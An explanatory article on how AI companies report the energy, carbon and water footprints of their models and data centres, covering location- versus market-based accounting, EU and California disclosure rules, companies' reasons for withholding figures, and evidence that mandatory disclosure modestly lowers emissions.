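A few companies have published figures for single requests, including Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt. In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Large 2 model that also counted the manufacture of servers. Mistral estimated that the model's training and first 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281 million litres of water. But it combined training and use in one total, so readers can't check the claim that inference dominates.

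### Two carbon figures for the same electricity

A company can report very low or very high emissions for the same data centre, depending on which of two permitted accounting methods it uses. **Location-based** accounting multiplies the electricity the data centre uses by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. **Market-based** accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a kilowatt-hour covered by a wind farm's certificate usually counts as zero emissions.

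For example, a data centre that uses 876 GWh a year on a grid that emits 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour would have location-based emissions of 438,000 tonnes. If the operator bought wind certificates for 95% of the electricity, its market-based emissions would fall to about 22,000 tonnes, even though the same power stations might be running as before.

The Llama 4 card, for example, gives a location-based figure of 1,999 tonnes for training. The market-based figure is zero because Meta matches all of its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy.

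Google's study of its Gemini prompts shows how much the choice of accounting method can affect a widely quoted number. It reports 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, using market-based accounting and including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. At the UNU-INWEH report's world-average factor, the 0.24 Wh of electricity used per prompt would produce about 0.10 grams, before counting any hardware. Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres covers only cooling, and the report's factor would add about 2.4 millilitres for generating the electricity. A user who compared Google's figures with those of Aczel and colleagues might think Gemini was far cleaner than ChatGPT, when much of the difference comes from the accounting.

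Location-based accounting has a weakness too. If a company's contract does add a wind farm to the grid, its location-based figure barely changes, even though emissions fall. Companies therefore have a fair case for publishing a market-based figure, but not for publishing it alone. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies follow, already requires both figures where companies can buy clean-power certificates. Many companies still put the lower figure in their headlines and the higher one in an appendix.

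In October 2025 the Protocol proposed stricter market-based rules. A company would have to match its electricity use with clean power generated in the same hour and on a grid that could deliver it. A data centre in Virginia could no longer cover its night-time use with solar power generated at noon in another region.

The figures that Aczel and colleagues want avoid this problem, because neither local grid factors nor world averages change when a company buys a certificate. Guterres asked for a company's "full" impact but did not specify a method, so under his initiative one company could report zero and another its whole location-based footprint, and both could say they had complied.

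### What the law requires

Axios notes that no law requires companies to report many of the figures Aczel and colleagues want, and that no common standard exists for the ones they do report. The European Union comes closest to requiring these figures, with separate reporting rules for data centres and AI models.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, reused heat and renewable power, every year | The European Commission and national governments; the public database gives only combined totals |
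| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | A model's known or estimated energy consumption | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Greenhouse gas emissions | The public |

The directive also requires operators to publish information about their own data centres, but exempts anything the law protects as a business secret. Under the reporting rules adopted in 2024, officials must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so a resident of a town with one large data centre can't look up the centre's water use in the EU database. The energy labels due in 2027 should make some information about each site public.

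The AI Act's disclosure duty covers energy but not carbon, water or land, and most developers of open-source models are exempt. It has applied to new models since August 2025, while developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Developers that don't know how much energy a model used can estimate it from the amount of computing involved. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which they report the energy used in training, so regulators may learn little about the energy used in inference.

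Even an official with access to both sets of European data couldn't calculate one model's water footprint, because data centre reports don't show which models ran there and a model's documentation doesn't have to list the data centres that ran it. Adding each model's electricity use in each country to the AI Act's documentation would be a simple way to connect the two.

Reports under California's law are public, but they cover only greenhouse gases and give only company-wide totals. The first reports, due in 2026, include a company's own emissions and those from the electricity it uses. Starting in 2027, reports must also include emissions from suppliers, which for an AI developer can include those from rented servers.

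### Why companies hold back

Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental impacts, told Axios that AI companies are reluctant to share much because they compete with one another and many are publicly traded. Their concern has some basis, because a competitor could estimate a company's costs from the energy used per task and get some idea of a new model's size from the electricity used in training.

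Companies could protect most of these secrets by publishing figures a year late or as ranges, and an auditor could check the exact figures in confidence. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold company-wide totals, since Meta, Google and Microsoft publish their electricity use and still compete fiercely.

Operators also cite security, because a detailed map of a data centre's power supply and cooling could help an attacker. But yearly totals for electricity and water reveal little about how those systems are laid out. Planning records and satellite images already show where most large data centres are, and Microsoft now publishes figures by location.

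The companies' best argument against disclosure is the lack of an agreed method. If one company counts idle servers and the water used by power stations while another leaves them out, the more honest company looks worse. Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint and that she would like "one holistic interoperable standard". Amazon's support for a future standard would be more persuasive if the company published its electricity use now, which needs no new method. Companies could also start from ITU's guidelines.

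Google objects that a worldwide average for water efficiency would hide how it manages water according to local risk. Google is right that an average reveals little about scarcity, but publishing figures for each site would solve that problem.

Experts also disagree about how much water use companies should be accountable for. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a Californian water research group, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for water used by power stations. He still thought the question was legitimate, because raising it would push companies towards renewable sources that need little water. If companies reported cooling water and power-station water separately, readers could decide how much responsibility to assign.

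### Whether disclosure lowers footprints

Other industries offer some evidence that disclosure leads to modest cuts. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by nearly half in the first decade or so. Disclosure wasn't the only cause of that fall. Governments tightened other pollution rules over the same period, and some factories changed how they estimated their releases.

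Studies with comparison groups find smaller effects. The UK has required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' industrial sites with similar European sites that the rule didn't cover. Emissions from the covered sites fell by about 8% relative to the others. Many of the sites' emissions were already in a public EU register, so the drop seems to have come from presenting the figures to investors under the company's name.

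Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions fell by a similar amount, 7.9%, at American facilities after a federal programme began publishing them. His evidence suggests that managers cut emissions partly because they could see how they compared with their peers. This supports Aczel and colleagues' demand for comparable figures, since AI companies can't benchmark themselves against competitors who measure something else.

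An 8% cut in emissions would be worthwhile but would not offset AI's growth. It would lower the report's 2030 projection for data centres from 399 to 367 million tonnes, still nearly twice the 2025 figure. The cut could also be smaller for AI companies, because their investors mostly reward growth, while steelmakers have to explain their emissions to investors who expect steady output.

Disclosure is likely to achieve more where someone can act on it. A water authority can use a site's figures to set a permit, and a business can choose a provider that uses less energy for the same work. Gamazaychikov doesn't expect new regulation soon, so he expects pressure from customers, such as consumer brands, to bring more transparency. Those customers would need energy figures for the tasks they buy, which a technology company's annual total doesn't provide.
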